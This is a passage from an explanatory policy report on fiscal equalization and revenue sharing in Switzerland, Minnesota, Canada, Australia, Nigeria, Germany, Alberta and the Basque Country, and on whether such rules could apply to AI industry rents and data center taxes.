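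The constitution gives three-quarters of the revenue to the cantons where the companies are taxable and one-quarter to the federal government. Suppose a multinational earns 1 billion francs in a canton that taxes it at 12%. The top-up is 30 million francs. The canton receives 22.5 million, which it must share with its municipalities, and the federal government receives 7.5 million.

Poorer cantons benefit mainly indirectly. A canton's share of the top-up counts as additional tax revenue in the equalization system, so a rich canton that receives a lot also contributes more. The federal government must first use its quarter of the top-up to cover any equalization costs the tax causes, then spend the rest on making Switzerland attractive to business.

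The division of revenue was the most disputed part of the reform. The Social Democrats objected that most of the money would go to a few rich cantons, above all Zug and Basel-Stadt, and wanted a larger federal share. The cantons replied that they were losing their main advantage, low tax rates, and needed the revenue to keep the companies. In 2025, Basel-Stadt's voters approved a package that uses much of the new money to support business, including innovation subsidies. If a canton returns the tax to companies in another form, they effectively pay less than the 15% minimum, and less revenue is left to share.

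A clear advantage of the Swiss rule over the German treatment of BioNTech is that each level of government knows its percentage of the revenue in advance, and a canton cannot lose more than it gains because of how the tax is split. But three-quarters of the revenue stays with the host canton, where the profits already are. A country that adopted the same rule for AI companies would do little for its other regions unless, like Switzerland, it also had an equalization system.

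### The Twin Cities pool part of their growth

The Twin Cities region around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, Minnesota, shares revenue without any such system. Its cities and towns depend heavily on property tax, and in the 1960s they competed for offices, factories and shopping centers that would pay it. A 1971 state law made them share part of the gains. The suburb of Burnsville challenged the law, but Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld it in 1974.

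Each municipality contributes 40% of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax base since 1971 to a common pool. If a suburb had $10 million of such property in 1971 and has $60 million now, it contributes $20 million of tax base and keeps the other $40 million. Its houses do not count toward the contribution.

The pool then goes back to all municipalities according to population and wealth. Each one's weight is:

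population × (average property value per resident in the region ÷ the municipality's own value per resident)

A town with half the average property value per resident receives twice as much per resident from the pool as a town with the average value. Even the richest suburb receives something. Each municipality applies its own tax rate to its share of the pool. Businesses across the region pay a common rate on the pooled part of their property, so their tax bills depend less on which suburb they choose.

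The pool now contains more than a third of the region's commercial and industrial tax base. Saint Paul has long been a large net recipient, and Bloomington, the suburb with the Mall of America, has been a large net contributor. The arrangement narrows differences in commercial property but not in home values, and it does not account for what services cost. Competition for employers also continues, because the host still keeps 60% of the growth.

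Tax-base sharing has a political advantage over most equalization. In 1971, only future growth went into the pool, so nobody had to give up revenue they were already spending. That would be harder to arrange for data centers where the growth has already happened.

### Data centers and AI companies in the United States

American local governments can tax data centers more easily than any other part of the AI industry, because data centers cannot move once built. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centers supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in counties where the industry was well established. Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

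Most of Loudoun's data center revenue comes from an annual tax on computer equipment, which loses most of its taxable value within about five years. The county therefore depends on companies continually replacing their servers. As in Mainz, a few companies' investment decisions can cause a budget shortfall. But Loudoun's risk is smaller in one respect, because companies owe the tax whether or not they make a profit.

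Virginia considers what a county can afford when it distributes school aid, but it measures this by real estate, income and retail sales, so it overlooks the revenue a county gets from the servers themselves. This is the reverse of the BioNTech problem, in which Germany charged a state for revenue it did not have.

A regional pool on the Twin Cities model would spread some of the benefit. If a new data center added $1 billion to the tax base of a rural county with 10,000 of a region's 200,000 residents, the county would put $400 million into the pool. If the pool were divided by population alone, the county would get $20 million back, leaving it with $620 million. The other counties would gain $380 million, or $2,000 of tax base per resident. At a tax rate of 1%, that yields $20 a year for each of their residents, compared with $620 in the host county. The host would still have a strong reason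 to accept the data center, and its neighbors would receive something for the traffic and power lines.

How much value is pooled depends heavily on what counts as taxable property. Minnesota generally does not levy property tax on business equipment, so a copy of its law would pool the value of a data center's building but not its servers, which are worth far more. Tax exemptions, which many states use to attract data centers, would shrink the pool further.

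In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed a national alternative. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that his plan would limit tax benefits for new data centers and place an excise tax on them to help affected communities and workers. They doubt that a special tax on AI would raise enough to matter for the federal budget. Even a modest sum could still matter to a small county's budget.

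None of this reaches the profits of the companies whose models run in the data centers. Most American cities cannot tax profits as Mainz does. States can, but California and most others tax a company according to where its customers are. An AI developer in San Francisco therefore owes California little corporate tax on what it sells in Texas. In this limited sense, states with no AI industry already share in the corporate tax base.

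California's windfall comes mostly from the state income tax that resident employees and founders pay on their stock and on the gains when they sell it, at the same rates as on wages. The money reaches the rest of California through the state budget, a large part of which goes to schools, but it does not reach Nevada or Mississippi. Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State*, expect AI to shift more income from labor to capital, which would make it matter more where shareholders live.

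If the United States had Germany's 63% equalization rate between states, California, with between 11% and 12% of the population, would keep about 44 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. About $5.6 billion of a $10 billion surge would go to other states. If that revenue disappeared, California would bear only 44% of the loss, which could matter a lot to a state whose analysts warn of large deficits when the AI boom ends.

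Whether equalization worked as insurance for California would depend on when the state had to pay. Suppose the $10 billion arrived in one year and vanished in the next. If the formula used current revenue, the state would pay its $5.6 billion while it had the money. If it used the previous year's revenue, as Germany's does for trade tax, the bill would arrive after the boom had ended, and California could pay it only if it had saved enough. A rule that voters approved in 2014 already requires the state to use part of its revenue from unusually high capital gains for reserves and debt, but lawmakers designed it only to protect California's own budget.

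## How have federations shared oil, gas and mineral wealth?

If a barrel of oil costs $40 to produce, including a normal return for the company, and sells for $90, the other $50 is rent. The government that owns the oil can collect much of this rent through royalties, which companies pay for the right to extract. Canada, Australia and Nigeria have all had to decide how much of this revenue the producing region may keep. Canada counts only part of the revenue when calculating equalization payments, and then caps the payments. Australia counts all of it, but since 2018 has guaranteed its main mining state a minimum share of a national tax. Nigeria reserves a fixed percentage of the revenue for the states that produce the oil.

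### Why resource revenue is hard to equalize

Resource revenue differs between regions far more than other revenue does. *Not all quiet on the equalization front in Canada* (Lévesque 2024) compares how much revenue each province can raise per resident. Excluding resources, this amount ranges from 70% of the average in Prince Edward Island to 116% in British Columbia. For resources alone, it ranges from zero in Prince Edward Island to 474% of the average in Alberta.

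Resource revenue also changes quickly, for reasons provincial governments don't control. Global News' *Alberta expecting $18B budget turnaround propelled by oil royalties* (2026) reports that Alberta expects almost C$29 billion from resources this fiscal year, more than its record of C$25 billion in 2022-23, and that it expects its budget to improve by C$18 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Newfoundland and Labrador expects oil windfall, balanced budget after soaring prices* (2026) reported in November that the province expects more than C$1 billion in extra oil revenue because the war in Iran raised prices.

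Residents of producing regions often regard resource revenue as theirs, and Canada's constitution does give it to the provinces. The federal government pays for equalization but cannot collect Alberta's royalties. If Alberta received another C$10 billion in royalties and the equalization formula counted half of it, the average revenue counted would rise by C$125 per resident across the roughly 40 million people in the provinces. The five provinces that have received equalization every year since 1957 have about 12 million people. Without other limits, Ottawa would owe them another C$1.5 billion a year and would have to pay it from its own taxes. Lévesque, who once led the federal finance department's work on equalization, writes that fear of such costs led to the 2009 rule that ties total payments to GDP.

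### Canada: partial inclusion and a cap

Canada's equalization formula counts either half of resource revenue or none, whichever gives the province the larger entitlement. *Canada's Equalization Formula* (Lambert-Racine and Roy-César, 2024) calls this a political compromise. An expert panel had recommended in 2006 that the formula count half, but the government had promised voters that it would count none.

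Prince Edward Island has no resource revenue, so counting half of resource revenue in the comparison adds about C$430 per resident to its entitlement. Newfoundland and Labrador gets a larger entitlement when no resource revenue counts. In the calculation for 2024-25, its other tax bases could yield C$8,601 per resident, compared with an average of C$10,834, so its entitlement was C$2,233 per resident.

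Without a cap, Newfoundland would keep its oil revenue, receive the C$2,233 as well, and end up with more money per resident than Ontario. The cap counts all resource revenue and prevents equalization from lifting a recipient above the poorest province that receives nothing. When recipient provinces hold at least half of Canada's population, which in practice happens when Ontario qualifies, the limit is the recipients' average instead. According to Lévesque, the cap cut Newfoundland's entitlement to C$474 per resident. Saskatchewan had an entitlement of about C$860 before the cap, but it received nothing because its C$2,880 per resident in resource revenue already put it above Ontario.

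For a province at the cap, each extra dollar of oil revenue eventually reduces equalization by a dollar. Newfoundland therefore argues that the formula effectively counts all of its resource revenue, and Lévesque finds that hard to dispute.

The loss also comes late. Payments depend on a weighted average of three years of data, the most recent of which is two years old, according to the Government of Canada's *Equalization Program*. Under the current formula, this year's oil revenue would first reduce Newfoundland's entitlement in 2028-29 and would still affect it in 2030-31, whatever the price of oil is by then. Parliament must renew the program by the end of March 2029, so the formula may change before 2030-31.

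### Newfoundland and Labrador's lawsuit

Newfoundland's dispute with Ottawa began with its offshore oil industry. Everyone involved in a 1985 agreement understood that oil revenue would reduce the province's equalization payments, so Ottawa promised temporary compensation. This would shrink each year after production began. In 2005, with the compensation running out, Ottawa agreed to replace the whole loss for eight years. Ontario objected most strongly, because the payments would make Newfoundland richer than Ontario. The expert panel proposed the cap in 2006.

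In June 2024 Newfoundland and Labrador sued. Canada's constitution commits the federal government to the principle of payments that let provinces offer "reasonably comparable" services at reasonably comparable tax rates, and the province said the formula failed to do this. Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Equalization Statement of Claim Filed in Supreme Court of Newfoundland and Labrador* (2024) lists four complaints:

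- The formula ignores what services cost.
- The cap reduces payments to provinces with resources.
- When entitlements add up to less than the fixed total, only recipient provinces share the surplus.
- The total can grow only as fast as GDP.

Newfoundland and Labrador has more than 500 communities and almost 10,000 kilometers of road. In an earlier statement, its government estimated that the cap had cost the province about C$3.2 billion over five years (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, 2024).

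SaskToday's *Sask. seeks to intervene in equalization formula challenge* (2025) reported that Saskatchewan asked to join the case, complaining that its taxpayers contribute about C$786 million a year to equalization through federal taxes and had received nothing for 18 years. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a legal advocacy group, intervened on the other side, arguing that the constitution leaves the equalization method to elected governments. It repeats this position in *CCF pleased that Newfoundland has discontinued its equalization challenge*.

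A new provincial government dropped the case in May 2026, before a court decided who was right. Its finance minister still called the formula "unfair" two months later (Ardis, 2026, *Finance Minister Expects Premier to Raise Topic of "Unfair" Equalization Formula*).

### Should all resource revenue count?

The argument for counting all resource revenue in fiscal capacity is that a dollar of royalties pays for the same public services as a dollar of income tax. Producing provinces spend most of their resource revenue as it arrives, which lets them tax less or spend more than their neighbors. Lévesque concludes that there is no reasonable case for excluding this revenue entirely. He also notes that the capped payment already brings Newfoundland up to Ontario's fiscal capacity.

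Opponents of full inclusion reply that oil is an asset, so a province that sells it is exchanging one form of wealth for another. Lévesque accepts this in principle and says provinces should follow Norway, which saves oil revenue in a fund and spends only the fund's income. But if a province saved this way, the argument would justify counting only the fund's income, and Canada's producing provinces mostly don't save.

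Incentives are a better argument for counting less resource revenue. A poor province that loses a dollar of equalization for each dollar of royalties has little fiscal reason to approve a mine, especially if it must pay for roads, inspectors and cleanup. Newfoundland makes a similar point about the cost of developing and regulating its resources. This seems to justify deducting those costs, or counting somewhat less than 100% of the revenue, but not ignoring it. Newfoundland would not necessarily gain if Canada measured all service costs as Australia does. Lévesque warns that savings from lower wages and living costs in small provinces could outweigh the added cost of their longer roads.

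Counting the resource revenue a province actually collects also misses rent that the province passes on through low prices. Canada applies average rates to other taxes, but the panel saw no workable standard rate for resources because every mine and oil field has different costs. Quebec owns large hydroelectric dams and sells the power to its residents at the lowest prices in the country, so much of the rent reaches households and factories as cheap electricity and never appears in the formula. If Quebec's power company raised its profits by C$100 million, the province would lose about C$70 million in equalization. Ideally the formula would measure the rent itself, but Lévesque doubts that anyone can build a reliable method.

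### Australia: a floor for Western Australia

Western Australia has about a tenth of Australia's people and produces nearly all of the country's iron ore. Australia's formula for sharing GST revenue aimed to equalize the states fully, so a large rise in Western Australia's royalties greatly reduced its share.

The Commonwealth Grants Commission expresses each state's share of GST revenue as a relativity. A relativity of 1 gives a state the same amount per resident as an equal division would, and 0.5 gives it half as much. Western Australia's relativity fell from 1.03 to 0.37 in the decade to 2014-15, the economist Saul Eslake writes in Pearls and Irritations' *The Productivity Commission has exposed the failure of WA's GST windfall*. It then dropped to about 0.30, the lowest any state had ever received. The state's royalties more than made up for the lost GST, but the formula used data from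 earlier years, so its share was still falling when iron ore prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015.

Western Australia had another complaint, which followed from its dominance of one tax base. Suppose a state has a share *b* of a national tax base and a share *s* of the population. It raises its tax rate and collects one more dollar. This raises the average rate, so under full equalization the state loses:

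*b* − *s*

A state loses almost nothing on payroll tax, because its share of the tax base is close to its share of the population. A state with 95% of the iron ore and 10% of the people loses 85 cents per dollar. Standard tax rates are meant to prevent such losses, but they fail almost completely for iron ore.

In 2018 the federal government changed the rules over the objections of every other state. According to the Productivity Commission's summary, reprinted in Fremantle Shipping News (2026), the reform set a minimum relativity of 0.70 from 2022-23 and 0.75 from 2024-25, phased in a guarantee that no state's fiscal capacity would fall below that of New South Wales or Victoria, whichever was higher, and added federal money to the GST pool. The other states also won a temporary promise that they would be no worse off than under the old system.

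In 2026-27, the second guarantee lifts Western Australia to the relativity of New South Wales, about 0.82, so the 0.75 floor has no effect (Commonwealth Grants Commission, 2026). Western Australia will receive about A$9.3 billion.

### Who pays for the floor

Western Australia's extra money comes out of the GST pool, which leaves less for the other states. The federal government compensates them from its general budget, so the cost falls on taxpayers throughout Australia, including those in Western Australia.

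The reform was supposed to cost about A$5 billion by 2024-25, but it cost almost A$23 billion because iron ore prices stayed high. The government had expected the mining boom to fade, which would have let Western Australia's relativity recover and kept the cost of the guarantees low. The Commonwealth Grants Commission's latest annual estimate is A$6.6 billion for 2026-27, made up of A$5.5 billion in compensation to the states and A$1.1 billion added to the pool. *'A costly mistake'* (Breunig, 2026) uses figures compiled by Eslake to put Western Australia's total gain by 2028-29 at about A$43 billion.

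The promise to the other states ends in 2029-30, after which they will bear the cost themselves unless the government extends the promise. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, warns in *GST distribution reforms* (2026) that higher iron ore prices or production could double the compensation to A$12 billion a year.

That document, the interim report of an inquiry required by the 2018 law, concludes that the reform achieved almost none of its objectives. In 2024-25 Western Australia received enough GST to meet 113% of its assessed needs, while the other states received enough to meet 98% of theirs before compensation. Giving the other states the same fiscal capacity as Western Australia would have cost another A$47 billion that year.

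The commission also found that the second guarantee can produce strange results. If a bushfire raises New South Wales's costs, that state's relativity rises. Western Australia's relativity then rises too, at the expense of the remaining states, even though Western Australia had no fire.

The inquiry found little evidence that incentives under the old system had influenced state policy, and found that those incentives have improved only marginally since. It accepted that a state's dominance of a tax base was a real problem. It would prefer to return to the old formula and have the federal treasurer direct the Grants Commission to correct that problem where it is costly. If the government will not go that far, the inquiry's fallback is to remove the guarantee linked to New South Wales and Victoria, keep the 0.75 floor and make the compensation permanent.

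Mathias Cormann, who helped design the reform as finance minister, defends it in *Unwinding the 2018 GST reforms would take Australia backwards*. He argues that its high cost shows how much the old formula would have kept taking from Western Australia. He notes that the state still gives up a quarter of an equal share at the floor, and that the odd results are theoretical and would be easy to fix. He is also right that incentives to develop an economy may take decades to show their effects. But his argument about cost assumes that the old outcome was unfair. If the aim is similar services everywhere, a state with extraordinary royalties should receive much less.

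Politics will probably decide the matter. Eslake says the reform came about because both main parties wanted parliamentary seats in Western Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised "no change to WA GST arrangements whilst I'm prime minister" (Rovinsky 2026, *The Australian GST*). The commission's final report is due by December 31.

### Nigeria: a fixed share for the producers

Derivation is the rule that a region keeps a set share of revenue from resources extracted there. Nigeria's constitution gives oil-producing states at least 13% of the oil revenue that the rule covers. The rest goes into a common pool for the federal government, all the states and local governments, so the producing states also receive part of that.

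Nigeria's 13% minimum came out of a long conflict. At independence in 1960, the country's regions were entitled to half of the royalties from their minerals. The Eastern Region, which had much of the oil, tried to secede in 1967, and a civil war followed. Military governments then cut the producing areas' share to a few percent. Meanwhile, oil spills damaged farmland and fishing waters in the Niger Delta, whose inhabitants saw little of the revenue. In 1995 the military government executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists from the Ogoni people, who had campaigned against the pollution and for a share of the oil wealth. The constitution that returned Nigeria to civilian rule in 1999 included the 13% minimum.

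This gave the producing states a legal claim that a finance minister cannot cancel. But armed groups in the Niger Delta still attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers in the following decade, until the government offered an amnesty in 2009.

Nigeria's 13% oil derivation share is still in dispute, partly because it is a minimum, as *Nigeria's 13 Percent Oil Derivation Rule Explained* (Diarra, 2026) points out. Former president Olusegun Obasanjo recently called 13% "the beginning", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), which also described doubts about how governors in the delta spend the billions they already receive. Two weeks later, allAfrica reported that the Pan Niger Delta Forum, a regional lobby, had demanded 50% to deal with pollution and its effects on health.

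The states must also agree on where the oil comes from. In November the federal revenue commission began another inspection of oil and gas wells to determine how to divide the 13% among the producing states (Obiechina, 2026, *RMAFC advocates fair share of 13% revenue derivation among oil producing states*).

A derivation rule is much simpler than equalization because nobody has to estimate fiscal capacity or the cost of a school. But the producing state receives its share no matter how rich it already is. And because the money goes to state governments, a village beside a leaking pipeline may receive nothing.

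### How far AI resembles oil

AI rents, like resource rents, are large, uncertain and concentrated in a few places. But the two differ in other ways that affect how governments could share them.

| | Oil and minerals | Data centers | AI models and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the source move? | No | Existing buildings cannot, but new capacity can go elsewhere | Yes |
| Who owns it? | Usually a government, until extraction | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies |
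| How long can the rent last? | Decades, with large price swings | Unknown; servers age within a few years | Unknown; a better rival can end it |
| How visible is it? | Output and prices are fairly easy to check | The building is visible, the profit much less so | Hard to separate from a company's other profits |

A royalty is the price of something the public owns, such as the ore that Western Australia sells to mining companies. California can tax the profits of companies that develop AI models there, but it does not own the models. That weakens the objection that sharing AI revenue takes a region's property. A host community's claim would be closer to the Niger Delta's demand for compensation. Residents who live beside a data center's power lines and cooling equipment have a case for a guaranteed local share, even if they own none of the technology.

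AI rents are also harder to measure. Inspectors can count oil wells, and crude oil has a published price. A cloud company may report its income from AI, data storage and advertising together, and when it uses its own model to sell more advertising, nobody pays a separate price for the model. If a company charges users very little, much of the benefit goes to them and doesn't appear as profit, as with Quebec's cheap electricity.

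Nobody knows how long AI rents will last. An oil field can produce for decades, although its revenue may halve in a year. A model can lose its advantage as soon as a competitor releases a better one, and its developer must keep investing to stay ahead. Under Canada's lag of two to four years, a region could face a bill after its AI rent had gone, much as Rhineland-Palatinate faced a late bill. Australia made the opposite mistake when it assumed that a boom would end and promised compensation without a limit. A rule for AI would have to remain affordable whether the rents collapse or last. The risk of a sudden fall is also a reason to save part of the revenue, and some proposals for public wealth funds apply that idea to AI.

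The comparison with oil fails most clearly because AI assets are easier to move. A government that taxes mining too heavily may lose investment, but the ore stays in the ground and another company can extract it later. The owner of a data center can build the next one in another state or country, and must decide again where to invest each time the servers need replacing. Intellectual property, such as the rights to a model, can move to another country through a contract between two subsidiaries, without any engineers relocating. If a country applied Nigeria's rule to the profits from AI models, companies could influence which region received the 13% by choosing where to hold those rights.

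## Why do rich regions keep paying, and when do they refuse?

Politicians in Bavaria, Alberta and Catalonia have complained about equalization for decades, yet taxpayers in all three still pay for it. Rich regions may keep paying because they get something in return, such as insurance or a larger market, or because it is hard to stop. The difference matters for AI rents because a region inside a federation may have no way to refuse, while a country that hosts AI companies would need a reason to share.

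### Insurance against decline

A region that is rich today may need help later. Bavaria was largely agricultural after the Second World War and was usually a recipient until the late 1980s. North Rhine-Westphalia, the old center of German coal and steel, was a donor for decades and now receives about €1 billion a year. Ontario, long Canada's industrial core, first qualified for equalization in 2009.

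A government that doesn't know whether it will be rich or poor should therefore want some equalization. If a region's capacity is *c* percent of the average and the equalization rate is *r*, it ends up with:

*c* − *r*(*c* − 100)

At Germany's rate of 63%, a state at 124% of the average gives up about 15 points, and a state at 71% receives about 18. A state that expected to alternate between those levels would break even if it spent about 45% of the time at the lower one, or 36% counting the main federal grant it would then receive. A cautious government would accept the arrangement even if its chance of being poor were somewhat lower, just as people insure their houses at a small expected loss. But Bavaria has been a donor for more than thirty years, and few people would put its risk of falling to Thuringia's level near 36%.

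Insurance is a good reason for a region to join an equalization system before anyone knows who will pay, but a weaker reason to stay once the region is an established donor.

### Shared markets and national identity

A rich region sells goods to its poorer neighbors and hires people they educated. Since 1990, western Germany has gained well over a million people from the east, many of them young and already trained. When donors complain, recipients can fairly reply that some of the money flows back in these ways.

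In economic models where people move freely, a rich region can gain by paying a poor one, because fewer people then move in and crowd its housing and schools. This assumes newcomers are a burden. If employers in the rich region are short of workers, its government may do better by letting the poor region decline.

National identity is another explanation, since people object less to paying for strangers they regard as fellow citizens. West Germany's states accepted the much poorer eastern states into full equalization in 1995, five years after reunification. Solidarity was only part of the reason, because the federal government also gave the states a larger share of VAT.

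The United States has a common market and a common identity but no general equalization program, so these are not enough to produce one. A shared language isn't necessary, since Switzerland has four national languages and 64% of its voters approved the reform behind today's equalization system in 2004. Zug, Schwyz and Nidwalden, three cantons that stood to pay, voted against the reform and had to pay anyway.

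### Constitutional duty

Germany's constitution requires appropriate equalization of the states' fiscal capacity. In *Strukturen und möglicher Reformbedarf beim Finanzkraftausgleich* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, the federal government says the purpose is to enable every state to carry out its tasks to a comparable quality. It adds that the constitution does not set up equalization as an economic competition, and that each state's voters should judge how their government spends the money.

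Canada's constitution is vaguer. Its equalization clause sets no amount, and no court has decided how much it requires. Australia's constitution doesn't require equalization at all, although Australia equalizes more fully than either. A generous system therefore doesn't need a constitutional duty. Such a duty mainly prevents a hostile majority from abolishing the payments by ordinary law, and it gives both sides a basis for arguing their case in court.

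### Donors in the minority

When a few regions are much richer than the rest, most regions are below the average and gain from equalization. In Germany, twelve of the sixteen states gained in 2025. The other four cannot block an equalization law because they hold only 20 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments that must approve such laws.

By that logic, the majority could take far more than it does. Donors limit their losses by being useful to national parties. The Christian Social Union (CSU), which governs Bavaria and runs only there, is also part of the federal coalition. Western Australia won its guaranteed minimum when both main parties wanted its seats. *Intergovernmental fiscal transfers and fiscal equalization in a time of consolidation* describes wealthy regions lobbying to limit their contributions. It also finds that regions with more political weight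 are more resistant to any change that might reduce their share. Seats in a central parliament can therefore protect an existing system as well as help donors change it.

How a government collects the money also affects whether rich regions keep paying. Alberta's government can't withhold Albertans' contribution, because it goes straight to Ottawa in federal taxes. In theory, voters also object less to a cost hidden inside a national tax than to a visible payment to another region.

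In 2020, Germany replaced the donor states' visible payments with smaller shares of VAT revenue. This made the money harder to withhold but did not satisfy the donors. Bavaria sued three years later, and its finance ministry still calculates and publicizes how much the system costs the state.

### What Bavaria wants

Bavaria's finance minister, Albert Füracker, says in Freistaat Bayern's *FÜRACKER* (2026) that the €11.7 billion the state gave up in 2025 would pay almost 150,000 teachers for a year. According to the same press release, Bavaria has given up almost €140 billion as a donor and received €3.4 billion as a recipient. The ministry probably did not adjust these totals for inflation, which would make the gap look larger than it is, because Bavaria received most of its money when prices were much lower and budgets much smaller.

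Whether the burden has grown depends on the measure. Bavaria's contribution rose from €7.5 billion in 2015 to €9.8 billion in 2024, but the German federal government calculates that it fell from 11.8% to 10.2% of the state's tax revenue before equalization. The government denies that the system has overburdened any donor, but its figures end in 2024. In 2025, Bavaria's contribution rose by a fifth, almost certainly faster than its tax revenue.

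Bavaria also complains that poor states have little incentive to increase their revenue, because they keep so little of any growth. Bavarian politicians call it unfair when Berlin, the largest recipient, offers residents free services that Bavarians pay for.

The recipient states answer both points. Even after equalization, Bavaria is further above its standard than any other state, and Berlin must make cuts elsewhere to pay for what it gives away. Smaller transfers would also leave the poorest states unable to provide the services expected of them under the constitution. Bavaria itself accepted help while building its industry.

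Recipients also have reason to worry about the system's dependence on one donor. Bavaria supplied 48% of the transfers between states in 2015 and 58% in 2025. If its car makers had a long slump, every recipient would lose money.

### What the constitution allows Bavaria to do

Bavaria contributes by receiving a smaller share of VAT, so it cannot withhold its contribution. It also cannot leave Germany, because the Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the constitution leaves no room for a state to secede. Its remaining options are to bargain, vote against equalization laws in the Bundesrat, or go to court.

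A German state can challenge a federal law without waiting for a dispute over a particular payment. Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly, explains that only the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of parliament may do this. Bavaria filed such a challenge to the equalization law in July 2023. An earlier one by three donor states, Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Hesse, led to a major ruling in 1999. Bavaria and Hesse sued again in 2013 but withdrew after winning the reform that took effect in 2020, so a lawsuit can be a bargaining tool even if the court never decides it.

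The court had recognized in earlier rulings that donor states could be outvoted. If states decided by majority alone, those that lost the vote would have no effective protection, according to *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Länder und ihrer Kommunen* (2026), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service. To address this, the court in 1999 required parliament to pass a law setting general standards first, and only later a law applying them to actual money. The delay should make it harder for politicians to predict who will gain, so that they choose the standards for better reasons than self-interest.

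This legal procedure applies the insurance argument and has the same weakness. Everyone in German politics knows that Bavaria is rich and Bremen is poor, and a short delay between the two laws doesn't change that. The court set no minimum interval, and parliament passed the laws about three months apart, in the autumn and winter of 2001.

Another option opens after 2030, when the federal government, the federal parliament or any three states together can demand new negotiations. If they do and no replacement takes effect within five years, the equalization law expires. Bavaria would need two other states to join it, and three others are currently donors.

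The court said in March 2026 that it intended to decide Bavaria's case that year. There were no reports of a ruling by early December.

### Temporary relief, and a threat

In May the federal government introduced a bill to reduce the donor states' contributions by €400 million a year from 2026 to 2029. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Länder und ihrer Kommunen* (2026) divides the relief among donors in proportion to their contributions. Larger federal grants replace exactly what each poorer state loses.

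Based on 2025 figures, the bill would lower the equalization rate for donors from 63% to about 61.7%. Bavaria would save about €230 million a year, or 2% of its contribution. The state's estimate is around €200 million, which Füracker called "a drop in the ocean". The bill would also give €250 million a year to poorer states with heavily indebted municipalities, and about €350 million a year to eastern states for old pension costs. Almost every state would then gain something, and federal taxpayers would bear the cost. At the end of May, both chambers still had to approve the bill.

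The quarrel sharpened in the autumn, when Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, called the whole system "rubbish" and "unfair" and threatened to reorganize it (*Söder nennt Länderfinanzausgleich Mist und droht mit Kündigung*, 2026). Conservative politicians had already threatened to cut Berlin's money if the Left party led the city's next government, although Rath (2026), in *Länderfinanzausgleich*, found no legal basis for this. Söder's party then proposed an "extremism clause" to withhold equalization money from states governed by the Left or the far-right AfD. The federal finance ministry thought the proposal unhelpful and said the constitution provided other ways to deal with violations, according to taz's *Länderfinanzausgleich* (2026).

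Interest in the idea extends beyond conservatives. Ronja Endres, the leader of Bavaria's Social Democrats, wants to examine whether states can withhold money from an AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt, as Bayerische Staatszeitung's *AfD-Regierung* reports. She fears that such a government would fund groups that oppose democracy. Her concern is serious, but withholding the money would punish a state's residents for how some of them voted. It would also make equalization more like foreign aid, because donors could decide whether the recipient deserved it.

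### Alberta's two votes

Alberta has voted once on equalization and once on leaving Canada. The results don't contradict each other, because the votes were on different questions.

| | October 18, 2021 | October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Keep or remove the constitution's commitment to equalization | Stay in Canada, or move toward a binding referendum on separation |
| Result | 61.7% to remove, 38.3% to keep | About 75% to stay, just under 25% for a binding referendum |
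| Turnout | Under 40% | 70.4% |

*The 2021 result and 2026 turnout are official figures; the 2026 shares are from the preliminary count.*

The 2021 vote could not change the constitution. That would take the consent of the federal parliament and at least seven provinces with half of Canada's population, and several of those provinces receive equalization. Removing the clause would not have stopped the payments either, because Ottawa makes them under an ordinary federal law. Jason Kenney, then premier, presented the vote as leverage for negotiations. Five years later, the clause is still there and the formula has barely changed.

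The 2026 ballot had ten questions, one about separation and the other nine mostly about immigration and constitutional change. Turnout on the separation question was 70.4%, according to the provincial election agency's *Referendum Official Results* (Chong, 2026). The results reported in *‘I will honour this mandate’: Smith vows not to hold another referendum* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) don't show how many people who voted to stay also want to end equalization. A voter could dislike the payments and still value a Canadian passport, access to markets or family in Ontario.

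About 640,000 Albertans voted in 2021 to remove the equalization clause, while roughly 500,000 voted in 2026 for a binding referendum on separation, even though turnout was far higher in 2026. Kenney estimated that committed separatists are 6% to 8% of Albertans and that many others wanted to "send a message". Premier Danielle Smith, who campaigned to stay, promised not to hold another vote on separation. She said an energy agreement with Ottawa and plans for a pipeline showed that Canada had listened. This suggests that federal energy policy mattered at least as much to discontented voters as the equalization formula.

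Albertans who object to equalization say that they help pay for services in provinces whose politicians oppose the pipelines that would carry Alberta's oil. They also point out that Alberta has received no equalization payments for decades, even when oil prices collapsed and unemployment rose. Equalization has not insured Alberta against these downturns because the province remained richer than most even in bad years.

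Defenders of the program reply that Albertans pay federal tax at the same rates as everyone else and pay more only because their incomes are higher. A nurse in Calgary owes the same federal income tax as a nurse in Halifax with the same salary. Alberta is also the only province without a provincial sales tax. On this view, equalization is part of national taxation, and a high-earning province subsidizes the others no more than a rich suburb does. Defenders are right about who owes the tax, but Albertans are still entitled to dispute the formula that determines where some of it goes.

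### The Basque exception

The Basque Country, one of Spain's richest regions, is an example of a donor that controls tax collection. Its three provinces collect income tax, corporation tax and VAT. The region then pays the central government an annual sum, the quota, for services it does not run, such as defense and diplomacy.

The quota starts at 6.24% of the cost of those services, a fixed share that negotiators set in 1981 to reflect the size of the Basque economy. For every €1 billion the central government spends on them, the Basque Country owes about €62 million before deductions. It has less than 5% of Spain's population, so it pays more than an equal share per person for common services. But it stays outside the main funds that equalize revenue among most other regions, and its contribution to poorer ones is small.

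The arrangement goes back to 1878. Francisco Franco abolished it in two of the three provinces during the civil war, and the democratic constitution of 1978 protects it as a historical right. Neighboring Navarre has a similar one. Unlike Catalonia, neither region had to persuade the others to grant it a new privilege.

Basque politicians say that their government also carries more risk. If a recession cuts Basque tax revenue, the region still owes the quota and gets no equalization payment. In effect, it has given up that protection to avoid contributing to equalization. Critics answer that this is an easy bargain for a rich region and leaves the Basque government with far more money per resident than regions that tax their people just as heavily.

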